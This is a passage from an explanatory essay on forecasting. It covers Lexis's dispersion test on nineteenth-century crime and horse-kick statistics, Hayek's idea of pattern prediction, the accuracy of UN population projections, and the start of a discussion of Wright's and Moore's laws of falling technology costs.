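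The philosopher Ian Hacking sees this as part of a broader nineteenth-century change. Laplace had treated probability as a way of coping with ignorance of the true causes. By the end of the century, many scientists accepted statistical laws as explanations whether or not exact laws underlay them.

The method works far better for gases than for societies. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, so by the square-root rule the chance variation in its properties is less than one part in a hundred billion. For 7,000 accused people, the chance variation is more than 1%. Unlike molecules, people also often make decisions in response to the same events, such as harvests, newspaper reports and revolutions.

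### Lexis's test

Quetelet and Buckle called their figures remarkably constant without saying how constant they should have been. As the encyclopedia article *Lexis, Wilhelm* notes, the economist John Maynard Keynes later complained that Quetelet and others had asserted the stability of social statistics with little evidence. The German economist Wilhelm Lexis supplied a test in the late 1870s. He compared the actual variation of a series with the variation that independent chance would produce if the underlying probability stayed the same:

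Q = observed standard deviation ÷ standard deviation expected from independent chance

If Q is close to 1, the series behaves like repeated draws from one unchanging urn. A value above 1 suggests that the underlying probability has changed, or that the cases influence one another. A value well below 1 would mean that something was keeping the total steady. This last case matters to the quarrel over fatalism because, if society had to fill a fixed quota of crime, the total should vary less than it would by chance.

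Applied to the figures that Quetelet and Buckle published, with the square-root rule supplying the expected variation, the test gives these results:

| Series | Yearly average | Observed standard deviation | Expected from chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manslaughters, France, 1826–29 | 233 | 6 | 15 | 0.4 |
| Suicides, London, 1846–50 | 242 | 21 | 16 | 1.4 |
| Accused of crimes against persons, France, 1826–29 | 1,863 | 57 | 43 | 1.3 |
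| Accused of crimes against property, France, 1826–29 | 5,308 | 300 | 73 | 4.1 |
| All accused, France, 1826–29 | 7,172 | 247 | 85 | 2.9 |

With only four or five years in each series, the smaller differences from 1 mean little. The manslaughter figures that impressed Quetelet were steadier than chance would usually make them, but about one four-year stretch in fourteen would be at least as steady by luck. He had also picked them from many series because they were steady. The property crime figures vary more than they would if the cases were independent chance events. Some of the excess may come from gangs, whose members appeared in court together, but the number of people accused also jumped by 11% between 1827 and 1828. Guerry attributed the growth in crime partly to young offenders who went back to stealing after prison.

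Lexis found that the year-to-year variation in the proportion of boys among newborns fitted his standard. Most of the interesting series did not, according to MacTutor's *Wilhelm Lexis*. Crime, suicide and marriage rates generally varied more than chance would explain, so the constant probability that Quetelet had assumed did not exist. The excess variation also counted against the idea of a binding quota. The early statisticians had found rates that stayed fairly steady while conditions did, and conditions could change.

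The test has a weakness that shows up when the numbers are small. Suppose that everyone's risk rises and falls together from year to year, typically by a fraction v of its average. For a count with average N, the variance formulas then give approximately

Q² = 1 + Nv²

A shared swing of about 3% is enough to produce a Q of 2.9 for the 7,172 people accused each year. For 233 manslaughters, the same swing would give a Q of only 1.1, which is too hard to distinguish from 1 in a few years of data. A series can therefore pass Lexis's test of stability because its risk is constant, or because it has so few cases that chance hides the changes. Sheynin (2019), in *Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz. The theory of population*, notes that the statistician Chuprov much later rejected the test.

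### Deaths by horse kick

The statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, who admired Lexis's work, looked for series with very small numbers. In 1898 he published counts of Prussian soldiers killed by horse kicks, which became the standard example of a Poisson process. His table, reproduced in *LaTeX source for Bortkiewicz on horse-kicks*, covers 14 army corps from 1875 to 1894.

He first analysed all 14, and then left out four that differed from the normal pattern. The Guard corps had 40 cavalry squadrons where the norm was 20, two others had 30 and 25, and the fourth had an extra division. The remaining ten corps gave 200 "corps-years", each recording the deaths in one corps in one year. They contained 122 deaths, or 0.61 per corps-year. If deaths occur independently at that rate, the expected number of corps-years with k deaths is

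200 × e^(−0.61) × 0.61^k ÷ k!

| Deaths in a corps-year | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 108.7 |
| 1 | 65 | 66.3 |
| 2 | 22 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0.1 |

The last column uses only the average from the data on deaths. If deaths occurred independently and by chance, 200 corps-years would include at least one with four or more deaths about half the time, so a corps that lost four men in one year need not have had bad discipline or vicious horses.

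The close fit does not prove that the risk was constant. With an average of only 0.61 deaths, Q would rise by less than 3% even if the risk swung by 30% from year to year in all the corps together. Such changes are easier to see when the corps are added together. For the ten similar corps, the yearly totals have a Q of about 1.15, within the range of chance. But for all 14, the totals ran from 3 deaths in 1875 to 18 in 1880, with an average of 9.8 and a Q of about 1.4. Independent deaths at a constant rate would vary that much in fewer than one in a hundred such tables. A forecaster who relied on the Poisson formula for the whole army's yearly deaths would therefore probably have been too confident.

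## What did Hayek mean by predicting a pattern?

Quetelet and his successors forecast totals. But the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) thought that a scientist studying markets, organisms or minds could often predict that a certain kind of order would appear, though not its details. He called such a forecast a pattern prediction, and the explanation behind it an explanation of the principle.

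A pattern prediction, in Hayek's sense, is about how actions fit together. Someone who knows football, for example, can predict that the side that concedes a goal will restart play from the centre, and that defenders will stay close to an opponent near their goal. This differs from forecasting a statistical regularity, such as a steady death rate or the number of goals in a season. A season's total is easier to forecast than the score of any one match, but counting goals would not reveal how the players' actions fit together. Knowing the pattern also does not help anyone predict an event, such as which team will win on Saturday.

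Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), uses the example of a ball game played by a few people of roughly equal skill. Someone who knew the state of their attention, hearts, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can collect those facts, so even someone who understands how each would affect the result cannot predict it scientifically. But a spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise this one and know what kinds of move to expect.

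### Explaining the principle

In the early 1940s, Hayek distinguished the natural sciences from the social sciences. In *Degrees of Explanation* (1955), he instead distinguished simple phenomena from complex ones, which put evolutionary biology in the same group as economics. *Hayek's Theory on Complexity and Knowledge* (Fiori, 2009) quotes his suggestion that physics may cover only phenomena in which so few variables are connected that researchers can treat them as a closed system, observing and controlling everything that matters.

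Where researchers cannot do that, they may still be able to explain how a kind of thing comes about. A biologist can explain how selection produces camouflage without reconstructing every step by which one species of moth got its colouring. Hayek regarded explanation and prediction as two aspects of the same thing, and thought that both came in degrees. He suggested that when a theory indicates only what kinds of events to expect, "orientation" might be a better word than "prediction" for what it provides.

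### Theories with blanks in them

Hayek developed the idea in *The theory of complex phenomena*, an essay he finished in 1961 and published in 1964. He began by showing that a pattern prediction can be wrong. If he tells a visitor that the rug in his study has a pattern of diamonds and meanders, the visitor can check, even though Hayek has not mentioned the size, colour or arrangement of the shapes. Likewise, a mineralogist who predicts that the crystals of a certain mineral will be hexagonal could be wrong.

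He then proposed measuring complexity by the smallest number of variables a model needs to reproduce the characteristic pattern, so a system can have many parts without being complex. A flask of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but the law it roughly obeys has only four variables: pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas. A model of competition needs far more, because competition produces its typical results only among a fairly large number of people.

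Fiori objects that Hayek's definition of complexity has two parts, the number of variables and the connections between them, but that only the number separates simple from complex phenomena, since simple ones have connected variables too. The number is also a poor guide to what can be predicted. Lorenz's 1963 model, which launched chaos theory, has three variables, and its long-run behaviour is unpredictable in detail. Hands (2018), in *Hypothetical Pattern Explanations in Economic Science*, borrows an opposite example from the philosopher John Matthewson. An Airbus A380 is extremely complex, but engineers can model it precisely, and one model serves for the whole fleet because the aircraft are so alike. Firms and species vary much more, and Hands suggests that this variety, combined with complexity, limits prediction.

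Hayek argued that the more variables a theory has, the more facts a forecaster must collect before using it to predict a particular event. He compared a theory to an algebraic equation. In simple cases, a scientist measures the quantities, puts them into the equation and calculates a result. In complex cases this may never be possible, and the theory stays "algebraic". Hayek thought such a theory could still be worth having, and might be the most a science would ever achieve.

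A small example, not Hayek's own, shows what an equation with blanks can predict. Suppose that at a price p, buyers want a − bp loaves of bread a day and bakers offer c + dp, where b and d are positive. If the government charges bakers a tax of t per loaf, they keep only p − t, and the price at which supply matches demand is

p = (a − c + dt) ÷ (b + d)

Nobody can calculate the price without the values of a, b, c and d. But the tax raises the price by t multiplied by d/(b + d), and that fraction is between 0 and 1, so the price will rise by less than the tax whatever the values are. If a tax of 20 cents raised the price by 30 cents, the prediction would be wrong.

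In the 1870s the French economist Léon Walras wrote equations of this kind for every good in an economy at once. Even if supply and demand responded to prices in a straight line, a system with 1,000 goods would have a million slopes to estimate, because the price of each good could affect every other. Hayek quoted Vilfredo Pareto, who developed the theory further, as saying that it could not be meant to calculate actual prices, since it would be "absurd" to suppose that anyone could find all the data. Hayek thought the obstacle was more than the quantity of data, because prices depend on what millions of people know about their own circumstances, and no observer can gather all of that knowledge in one place.

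He believed that Walras's equations nonetheless describe the general character of a market and the conditions under which supply will match demand. The equations may rule out less than he hoped. In the 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that rational behavior by every consumer puts almost no restriction on how market demand responds to prices. To get a definite prediction, an economist has to add assumptions, such as that b and d are positive in the bread example.

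Hayek's favourite example was natural selection. According to the theory, when organisms reproduce with heritable variations, some of which improve the chances of survival, they develop over time into a great variety of forms adapted to their surroundings. No one can deduce from this which species will exist a million years from now. But it would be strong evidence against the theory if horses began giving birth to foals with wings, or if cutting off a hind paw in generation after generation of dogs led to puppies born without that paw. Hayek thought people underestimate how much the theory rules out because they rarely try to imagine all the creatures that will not appear.

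The theory of natural selection also gives us reason to expect that bacteria will become resistant to a widely used antibiotic. We cannot predict from it which species will become resistant first, through which mutation or in what year, but the expectation is specific enough to affect how doctors prescribe.

### Why Hayek thought statistics could not help

Insurers cannot predict individual deaths, but they forecast the total well enough to stay in business. Hayek thought this method would not work for markets, and he took his reason from the American mathematician Warren Weaver. In *Science and Complexity*, Weaver (1948) divided scientific problems into three groups.

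Problems of simplicity involve two, three or four variables, such as the path of one ball on a billiard table. With ten or fifteen balls, the calculations become unmanageable. With millions of balls on an enormous table, the problem becomes easier again, because statistical methods can answer questions about averages, such as how many balls hit a stretch of the rail each second. Weaver called these problems of disorganized complexity. He also gave life insurance as an example, and the deaths by horse kick and the molecules in Maxwell's gas fit the description too. The statistical methods work only if the balls move haphazardly. If someone lined them all up parallel to one rail and rolled them straight across the table, they would never collide with one another, and averages based on haphazard motion would be wrong.

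Weaver used the term "organized complexity" for problems with many variables connected in an orderly way. One of his examples was two substances, one poisonous and one harmless, whose molecules have the same atoms in mirror-image arrangements. Counting the atoms would not explain why only one is poisonous. He also put the price of wheat in this group.

Hayek made the same point in a section of the 1964 essay whose heading describes statistics as "impotent" to deal with complex patterns. He argued that statistics makes large numbers of elements manageable by treating them as if they were not systematically connected. This is harmless if the connections do not matter, but it removes what a theory of a complex structure has to explain.

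Shuffling the elements shows the difference. If two people in different towns swapped places, the national number of deaths would hardly change. In Schelling's model of segregation, the number of agents of each type is fixed, and the result of interest is who lives next to whom, which a swap can change. The correlation formula for shared causes does not capture this either, because it gives every pair of cases the same ρ and leaves out which cases affect each other.

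Patterns and statistics overlap somewhat, though. A researcher can measure segregation by the average share of an agent's neighbours who belong to its own type, an aggregate that takes account of position. Hayek accepted that statistics could be informative when each unit counted is itself a complex structure, as in a survey of many animals of one species or of many languages. But he objected that such a survey shows how often certain features occur together, but not how an animal or a language works.

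His distrust of macroeconomic totals follows from this. In his Nobel lecture, given at a time of high inflation, he attacked the view that governments could guarantee full employment by keeping total spending high enough. He conceded that this was probably the only theory of unemployment with strong quantitative evidence, but still considered it false. He argued that economists could measure total demand and total employment, so they treated the correlation between them as the only causal connection that mattered. He thought widespread unemployment arises when the distribution of workers and other resources among industries does not match what people want to buy. Two countries could have equal total spending and equally large workforces, but one would have more unemployment if its customers wanted houses and most of its workers built ships.

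The example shows that a total can hide a mismatch, but not that mismatches caused the unemployment of the 1970s. Hayek admitted that nobody could measure how far actual wages and prices were from those that would put everyone to work. His argument also doesn't show that totals are hard to forecast. Employment and spending may rise and fall together for years, which is enough for a forecast as long as conditions stay the same. Hayek objected to governments that relied on this correlation to raise employment by increasing spending.

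### Can statistics reveal how a computer behaves?

Weaver was much more hopeful than Hayek about organized complexity. He wanted science to learn to deal with it within fifty years, and expected help from electronic computers and from mixed teams of specialists like those that had studied wartime problems such as how to organise convoys. His list of puzzles included what a gene is and how biological molecules copy their own pattern. James Watson and Francis Crick answered much of this only five years later by working out the structure of DNA. Hayek agreed that computers would make the calculations easy, but thought the difficulty was finding the facts to put into them, and that science could do little about that.

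Hayek made a stronger claim in the 1964 essay, using computers as his example. He argued that if computers were natural objects, people who found large numbers of them and tried to predict their behaviour would never succeed without the theory that determines how a computer is built, and that no amount of statistics correlating input with output would bring them any closer.

The claim is too strong if taken literally. For example, a box might have 20 switches and a lamp, with a hidden circuit that connects some of the switches and lights the lamp whenever an odd number of those are on. If the circuit includes at least two switches, someone who repeatedly sets all 20 at random will find no correlation between the lamp and any single switch. This supports Hayek, but the box has only about a million possible settings, so an observer could try them all and then predict the lamp perfectly without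 any theory. An observer who correctly guessed the kind of rule would need only 20 trials, turning on one switch at a time to see whether the lamp lit.

Trying every setting soon becomes impossible as the number of switches grows, since 100 switches have about 10³⁰ settings. If the circuit could follow any rule at all, the settings already tried would give no information about the others. Hayek was therefore right that a forecaster has to assume something about the structure. But the forecaster can assume much less than the full theory Hayek demanded, and then use records of input and output to help choose between possible rules.

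Knowing the theory may not be enough either. An encryption program's method is often public, but if it is as secure as cryptographers believe, nobody can feasibly predict its output without the secret key. The theory is then complete but one fact is missing, the kind of obstacle Hayek emphasised elsewhere.

Mihnea Moldoveanu, in an introduction to a reprint of *The theory of complex phenomena*, draws a different lesson from the example. Researchers who could read a computer's code would start to think about the computer in terms of algorithms instead of electrons, which would give them new hypotheses to test with statistics. In his view, theory determines what to count and statistics can still be useful. This is easier to defend than Hayek's claim that the statistics would not help.

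### How much does a pattern prediction risk?

The philosopher Karl Popper, a friend of Hayek's, held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, and that the more a theory rules out, the better it is. Moldoveanu illustrates this with orbits. Three points determine a circle, so a fourth observation can refute the theory that a planet moves in a circle. Refuting the theory that it moves in an ellipse generally requires more observations, because an ellipse can have more shapes.

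Hayek acknowledged that pattern predictions do badly by this standard. They are hard to refute because they are compatible with many different outcomes. He thought this was unavoidable when studying complex things, since a simple theory of them would probably be false. He preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to precise knowledge that was likely to be wrong.

Hayek could fairly say that natural selection rules out winged foals. But people who had never heard of the theory wouldn't have expected them either, so their absence is little evidence for it. In forecasting terms, the prediction shows no skill over the baseline. Hayek's answer was that common sense leads people to expect nothing very different from what they already know, and that they need the theory to know which new variations are possible. The prediction about antibiotics is a better test because someone without the theory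 might expect a drug that works today to keep working. The bread tax is also a fair test, since a natural first guess is that bakers will pass on all of it.

Hayek usually wrote as if the theory were complete and only the data were missing. In *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, Scheall (2015) calls the missing data the data problem and adds a theory problem, which is that the theory itself may omit relevant variables. On his scale, a statement that rules out nothing scores 0 and a prediction that leaves only one possible event scores 1. A theory with all the necessary variables but no data falls in between, and its score rises as researchers fill in the values. A theory that lacks some of the variables can predict only part of the pattern, and with too few variables it predicts nothing. There is no general way to rank a more complete theory with less data against a less complete theory with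 more data.

In the bread example, the equations assume that many bakers compete. If a few large firms dominate the market, the price may rise by more than the tax, depending on how buyers respond. More precise values of a, b, c and d would not correct the prediction, because the equations do not include the number of firms. Scheall presents the theory problem as a consequence of Hayek's own views, since Hayek had written that understanding almost any event in society requires knowledge from several disciplines. The problem still makes Hayek's position harder to defend, because forecasters may not know which factors they have left out.

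It also makes a failed prediction hard to interpret. If the price of bread rose by 30 cents after a 20-cent tax, the theory might be wrong, the bakeries might not be competing, or flour might have become more expensive that same week. Scheall points out that all sciences face this difficulty to some extent. But a laboratory researcher can often hold the other conditions fixed.

Hayek's own theory of recessions, from the 1930s, suffers badly from this. In the theory, the "natural" interest rate is the one that would balance voluntary saving with borrowing. Hayek argued that when banks lend below that rate, investors start projects that cannot pay off, and the resulting boom must end in a bust. But nobody can observe the natural rate, and Hayek never specified how long the boom might last, a gap Scheall notes in *Slaves of the defunct*. Until the bust comes, his followers can say it is still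 coming. Scheall compares this to forecasting rain every day and claiming success when it finally rains.

Adding a deadline to a prediction helps only if the deadline is short. Suppose recessions arrived at random, on average about once every six years, which is close to the American rate since 1945. A prediction of a recession within ten years would come true about 81% of the time, whatever the banks did.

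In his Nobel lecture, Hayek also forecast that substantial unemployment was bound to return as soon as inflation stopped accelerating. American unemployment did rise sharply when inflation fell in the early 1980s, but economists who explained unemployment by a lack of total demand expected that too. Between June 2022 and June 2023, American inflation fell from 9.1% to 3.0%, but unemployment was 3.6% in both months. A follower of Hayek could reply that this inflation had different causes, or that the damage would appear later. Keynes's followers can similarly say that a failed stimulus was too small or badly designed.

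In *Slaves of the defunct*, Scheall concludes that Hayek was wrong to call pattern predictions testable, and that his theory of recessions was too vague to count even as a pattern prediction. That seems right about predicting a bust with no date, but too harsh on the predictions about the rug and the bread tax, where it is clear what would count as a failure. In *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, Scheall allows that any theory that rules something out can be falsified by observing that thing. In *A Hayekian Explanation of Hayek's "Epistemic Turn"*, Scheall (2014) argues that Hayek's dissatisfaction with his work on business cycles led him to a method less open to the same disappointment.

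Biologists often accept models that explain only a pattern. Hands discusses one example, the Hawk–Dove game, which models animals of one species competing for a resource. It shows how selection acting on individuals can favour restraint over fights to the death. The model leaves out too much, including differences in fighting ability, to explain any actual contest, but it helps to explain why restraint is common across very different species.

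Whether a pattern prediction is enough depends on its purpose. Hayek thought that governments should act like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth without determining the shape of each plant, and pattern predictions suit that aim. Hands contrasts this with the study of invasive species, where the philosopher Alkistis Elliott-Graves finds general models of little practical use. An agency deciding whether to ban a plant needs to know whether that plant will take over a particular lake, and it can't learn this from a framework that lists all the possible causes of invasions.

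## How far ahead can population be forecast?

Population forecasts give numbers and dates, so unlike many of Hayek's pattern predictions, they are easy to check. The United Nations has published them since 1951. Its forecasts of the world total have usually been within a few percent of the outcome, even decades ahead. Its forecasts for single countries, and for the youngest and oldest age groups, have been much less accurate.

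### Carrying each age group forward

The UN uses the cohort-component method, which Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, describes. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period. The forecaster starts with the number of men and women in each five-year age group, subtracts the deaths expected over the next five years, adjusts for migration and moves the survivors up one group. For example:

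women aged 25–29 in 2030 = women aged 20–24 in 2025 × share who survive + net immigrants

Births fill the youngest group. To estimate them, the forecaster multiplies the number of women at each childbearing age by an assumed birth rate for that age. The forecaster then repeats the whole calculation, starting from the new population.

The people who will be 40 in thirty years are ten years old today. To forecast their number, a demographer needs a count of today's ten-year-olds, an allowance for deaths, which are rare at those ages, and a guess about migration, but not a forecast of birth rates. The further ahead the forecast goes, however, the smaller the share of the population that is already alive today. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) cites World Bank projections from 1998, in which about half of the people then alive would still be living in 2050 and make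 up a third of the population.

### Population momentum

A population can keep growing for decades after couples start having only enough children to replace themselves, because a large young generation has not yet had children. Demographers call this population momentum.

Take a country with no migration, where everyone lives to 90 and every couple has two children. In each thirty-year period, the people who were under 30 at the start have all their children and move into the middle group. The numbers are in millions:

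| | Under 30 | 30–59 | 60–89 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| In 30 years | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| In 60 years | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

The population grows by half, although each new generation is only as large as its parents' generation. After that it stays at 90 million.

Momentum also limits the error caused by a wrong fertility forecast, at least for one generation. If couples had 1.5 children each instead of two, the total would still rise, to 72.5 million in thirty years. With 2.5 children it would reach 87.5 million. The two totals differ by 15 million people, all of them under 30. The difference grows to 45 million after sixty years and 91 million after ninety, because by then the number of parents is also uncertain. The National Research Council estimates that uncertainty starts to compound after about 25 years, because until then most women of childbearing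 age will be people who were already born when the forecast was made.

### How accurate have the forecasts been?

In 1958 the UN forecast a world population of 6.28 billion in 2000, which was 3.6% above its 1998 estimate of 6.06 billion for that year. According to the National Research Council, UN forecasts for 2000 made from 1958 onwards missed by an average of 2.8%, and the worst, from 1968, was 7% too high. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compares UN projections going back to 1968 with more recent estimates of past populations, for years up to 2020. Most of these projections were within 1 or 2% of the estimates, and none was more than 5% out.

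Earlier forecasts did worse. In 1945 the American demographer Frank Notestein, quoted by Buettner, advised planners to assume at least 3 billion people by 2000, a number the world passed around 1960. The UN's first two forecasts were also too low, partly because they underestimated the population at the time. After China's 1953 census, the UN raised its estimate of the Chinese population by 100 million.

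The 1958 forecast succeeded partly by luck. By Keilman's figures, it overestimated yearly births by an average of 5.5 per 1,000 people and yearly deaths by 7 per 1,000 between 1950 and 1990. Either error alone would have made the forecast badly wrong within a few decades, but together they nearly cancelled out.

Forecasts for countries and age groups have larger errors. The National Research Council compared past UN and World Bank forecasts with later estimates and found these averages:

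| What was forecast | Years ahead | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Population of a country | 5 | 4.8% |
| Population of a country | 30 | 17% |
| Population of a country with 100 million people or more | 20 | 4% |
| Population of a country with under 1 million people | 20 | 19% |
| Children under 5 in Europe and Northern America | 15 | 12% too high |
| People aged 80 and over in Europe and Northern America | 15 | 12% too low |

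For people between about 15 and 64, forecasts for the major world regions were within 2%. Forecasters overestimated the number of children because they expected more births, and underestimated the number of old people because they expected them to die sooner.

Some of the error in a population forecast comes from its starting figure, because nobody knows exactly how many people are alive now. In past forecasts, the starting population was wrong by about 3% for the average country. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people, 35 million fewer than expected.

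### Why the world total does better

In a world total, overestimates for some countries offset underestimates for others. One set of forecasts from 1972 was off by an average of 18% for countries' populations in 2000, counting overestimates and underestimates alike. When the two were allowed to offset each other, the average forecast was only 8% too high. Migration errors should cancel out completely, because every emigrant from one country is an immigrant to another.

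If the countries' errors had been independent, they would typically have left an average error of about 2% among 100 countries, much less than the 8% that remained. But many of the errors had the same cause. Fertility in developing countries generally fell faster than forecasters expected, and all the UN forecasts for 2000 that the council examined were too high.

Forecasters who rely on errors cancelling out have little control over the result. Bulatao warns in *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections* that better data for only some countries could have unexpected effects on the world forecast. If an overestimate for one country has been offsetting an underestimate for another, correcting only the overestimate makes the world total less accurate.

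### How long does a forecast stay useful?

In 1981 the demographer Nathan Keyfitz compared about 1,000 forecasts with what happened. He concluded that the actual yearly growth rate had a two-in-three chance of being within 0.4 percentage points of the forecast. He considered forecasts usable for the next 5 to 20 years, but thought they gave almost no information about the population a century ahead.

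Population forecasts become less certain further ahead because errors in the growth rate compound. Suppose a forecaster expects a country to have 100 million people at some future date, but the growth rate could be 0.4 percentage points a year higher or lower than expected. The range is about 92 to 108 million if that date is 20 years away, and about 67 to 149 million if it is a century away. There would still be a one-in-three chance of the population falling outside the range.

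How far ahead forecasts are useful also varies by age group. CEPAR, an Australian centre for research on population ageing, defines a forecast's shelf life as the period over which at least 80% of past forecasts had errors of 5% or less. By this measure, Australian forecasts for age groups from 55 upwards last at least 20 years. Young adults are harder to forecast because they migrate more.

### The baby boom and South Korea

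Birth rates in many rich countries fell for decades before the 1930s, and many demographers expected these countries' populations to shrink. In 1935 the British statistician Enid Charles calculated that the population of England and Wales would drop from about 40 million to under 5 million within a century if fertility and mortality kept falling as they had recently. England and Wales now have more than 60 million people, partly because of immigration.

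Birth rates rose instead of continuing to fall. At the rates of the mid-1930s, an American woman would have had slightly more than two children on average. By the late 1950s the figure was about 3.7, and by the mid-1970s it was below 1.8. According to the National Research Council, forecasters anticipated neither the baby boom nor the bust that followed. The UN's forecasts from 1965 onwards overestimated the number of children in Europe and Northern America, an error Keilman attributes to the sharp fall in births.

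In both cases the cohort-component arithmetic was sound, but the assumed birth rates were wrong. Once the baby boomers had been born, their later effects were much easier to foresee. A demographer in 1965 could estimate fairly well how many Americans would turn 65 in 2025, but couldn't know how many would be born in 1975.

More recently, South Korea's statistics office has repeatedly misjudged the country's total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have at current birth rates. In 2016 its central projection was that the rate would rise from 1.24 in 2015 to 1.38 by 2050. By 2018 it had fallen to 0.98. In 2019 the office projected a low of 0.86 in 2021, followed by a recovery, but the rate fell to 0.81 that year and to 0.72 in 2023. It then projected 0.68 for 2024, but the rate rose to 0.75.

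Errors in forecasting births hardly affect the total population at first. South Korea had about 230,000 births in 2023 and about 52 million people, so a 20% error in births would have changed the total by less than 0.1% that year. If births stay below the forecast, school enrolment will be lower than forecast within a decade, and after about thirty years there will also be fewer parents.

### Putting probabilities on a projection

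*How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?* (Lutz and Goldstein, 2004) quotes a passage in which Keyfitz wrote that demographers were no more to blame for errors 20 years ahead than geologists who fail to announce an earthquake that far in advance. But he thought demographers had a duty to warn the public how large their errors were likely to be.

The UN traditionally warned of the uncertainty in its population forecasts by publishing high, medium and low variants, which made different assumptions about fertility but had no stated probabilities. The National Research Council checked nine sets of these variants. The actual world population was between the low and high variants in only about half of the forecasts for 5 or 10 years ahead, but in almost all of those for 15 years or more. The populations of seven world regions fell within the range less than 20% of the time at 5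 years and about 40% of the time at 20 years or more.

A high variant combines high fertility in every country and every year, as if all the forecast errors went in the same direction. In practice some of them cancel out, so a range that suits a single region will be too wide for the world.

A probabilistic projection accounts for uncertainty in birth and death rates by simulating many possible futures. For each one, a computer draws a path of these rates for every country, based on how they have varied in the past, and runs the cohort-component calculation. If population peaks before 2100 in 800 of 1,000 simulations, the forecaster puts the probability of a peak by then at 80%.

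The answer depends on how strongly the simulated errors are correlated, both across countries and from one year to the next. The council cites a calculation for the United States in which the range for the long-run average of fertility is about 60% as wide as the range for a single year, because high and low years partly offset each other. The simulations also depend on the past being a reasonable guide to the future, and a lasting change in how people decide to have children could push the actual population outside the range.

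The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% probability that world population will peak this century, up from around 30% a decade earlier. Such a large rise doesn't prove that the earlier figure was badly calibrated, because new evidence can take a well-calibrated forecaster from 30% to 80%. But this should happen for at most three in eight of the events first given a 30% probability. If it happened more often, more than 30% of those events would eventually occur.

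### When will world population peak?

The UN normally updates its projections every two years (Wilmoth, 2024, *Overview of the World Population Prospects 2024*), but in October 2026 the UN Population Division listed no revision newer than the 2024 one. In that revision, the world's population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls slightly to 10.2 billion in 2100. The figure for 2100 is 700 million lower than the UN expected a decade earlier (United Nations, 2024).

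Two newer forecasts disagree about when world population will peak. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria puts the peak around 2080 in the central scenario of *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026). The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put it in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They argue that world fertility may already have fallen below replacement in 2026, and that poorer countries no longer make up for low fertility in rich ones.

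| Forecast | Year of peak | Largest population this century |
|---|---|---|
| UN, 2019 revision | After 2100 | 10.9 billion, in 2100 |
| UN, 2022 revision | Mid-2080s | 10.4 billion |
| UN, 2024 revision | Mid-2080s | 10.3 billion |
| IIASA, central scenario, 2026 | Around 2080 | Slightly over 10 billion |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | 2056 | 9.0 billion |

It is difficult to forecast when population growth will turn to decline, because population changes so slowly around its peak. Between the UN's 2019 and 2022 revisions, the largest population expected this century fell by only about 5%, but the peak moved from after 2100 to the mid-2080s. In IIASA's central scenario, population has fallen just 2.4% from its peak by 2100. A demographer could therefore forecast the population of 2090 quite accurately and still be wrong about the year of the peak by decades.

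Forecasts for the middle of the century also differ more than the UN's past record might suggest. The US Census Bureau expects about 10.23 billion people in 2060, according to Vesti.az's *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (2026). That is over 1.2 billion more than the peak that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick forecast, so at least one of these forecasts will be wrong by more than 6%. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, around 4.4 billion people would be born by 2060, and the gap equals more than a quarter of those births.

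Beyond 2100, population projections depend almost entirely on assumptions about fertility. IIASA's highest scenario has 1.6 times as many people as its lowest in 2100 and 16 times as many in 2300, when the scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

### Bookkeeping and behaviour

The main source of error changes as forecasts extend further ahead. The National Research Council found that errors in the starting population count explained at least 60% of the bias in five-year country forecasts, but only about 10% in thirty-year forecasts. Better censuses can reduce these errors. Over longer horizons, wrong assumptions about fertility accounted for three to four times as much of the variation in errors as wrong assumptions about mortality. Migration mattered at least as much as fertility, and forecasters predicted its direction correctly in only 60% of cases.

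Everyone who will be over 30 in 2056 has already been born, so the main uncertainty in forecasting their number worldwide is how many people will die before then. For a single country, the forecaster also has to predict who will move in or out. Forecasting the number of people under 30 requires predicting behaviour, because it depends on how many children today's children and young adults decide to have.

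## Why do technology costs fall smoothly when inventions do not arrive smoothly?

Population forecasters can start by counting people who are already alive, but forecasters of solar prices have nothing similar to count, because many of the improvements that will lower prices do not exist yet. Naming future breakthroughs is also hard, and *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* did it poorly. Yet the costs of many technologies have fallen at a fairly steady rate for decades, and forecasters have had some success by simply extending the trend.

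### Two laws of falling cost

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aircraft fell by a roughly fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law, also known as the experience curve or learning curve, applies the same rule to other products:

C = C₁ · x^(−α)

Here x is cumulative production (all the units made so far), C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and α measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−α). If α is 0.32, the 200th unit costs 20% less than the 100th.

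Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, about how many transistors would fit on a chip. In its general form, it holds that the cost of a technology falls by a roughly fixed percentage each year:

C = C₀ · e^(−μt)

where C₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then and μ is the yearly rate of decline.

If making more of a product lowers its cost, a government can speed up the fall by buying more, but if costs fall with time for other reasons, the government could save money by waiting.

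Past data rarely show which law is right, because production of a successful technology tends to grow exponentially too. If cumulative production grows at a rate r, so that x = x₀ · e^(rt), then Wright's law becomes

C = constant × e^(−αrt)

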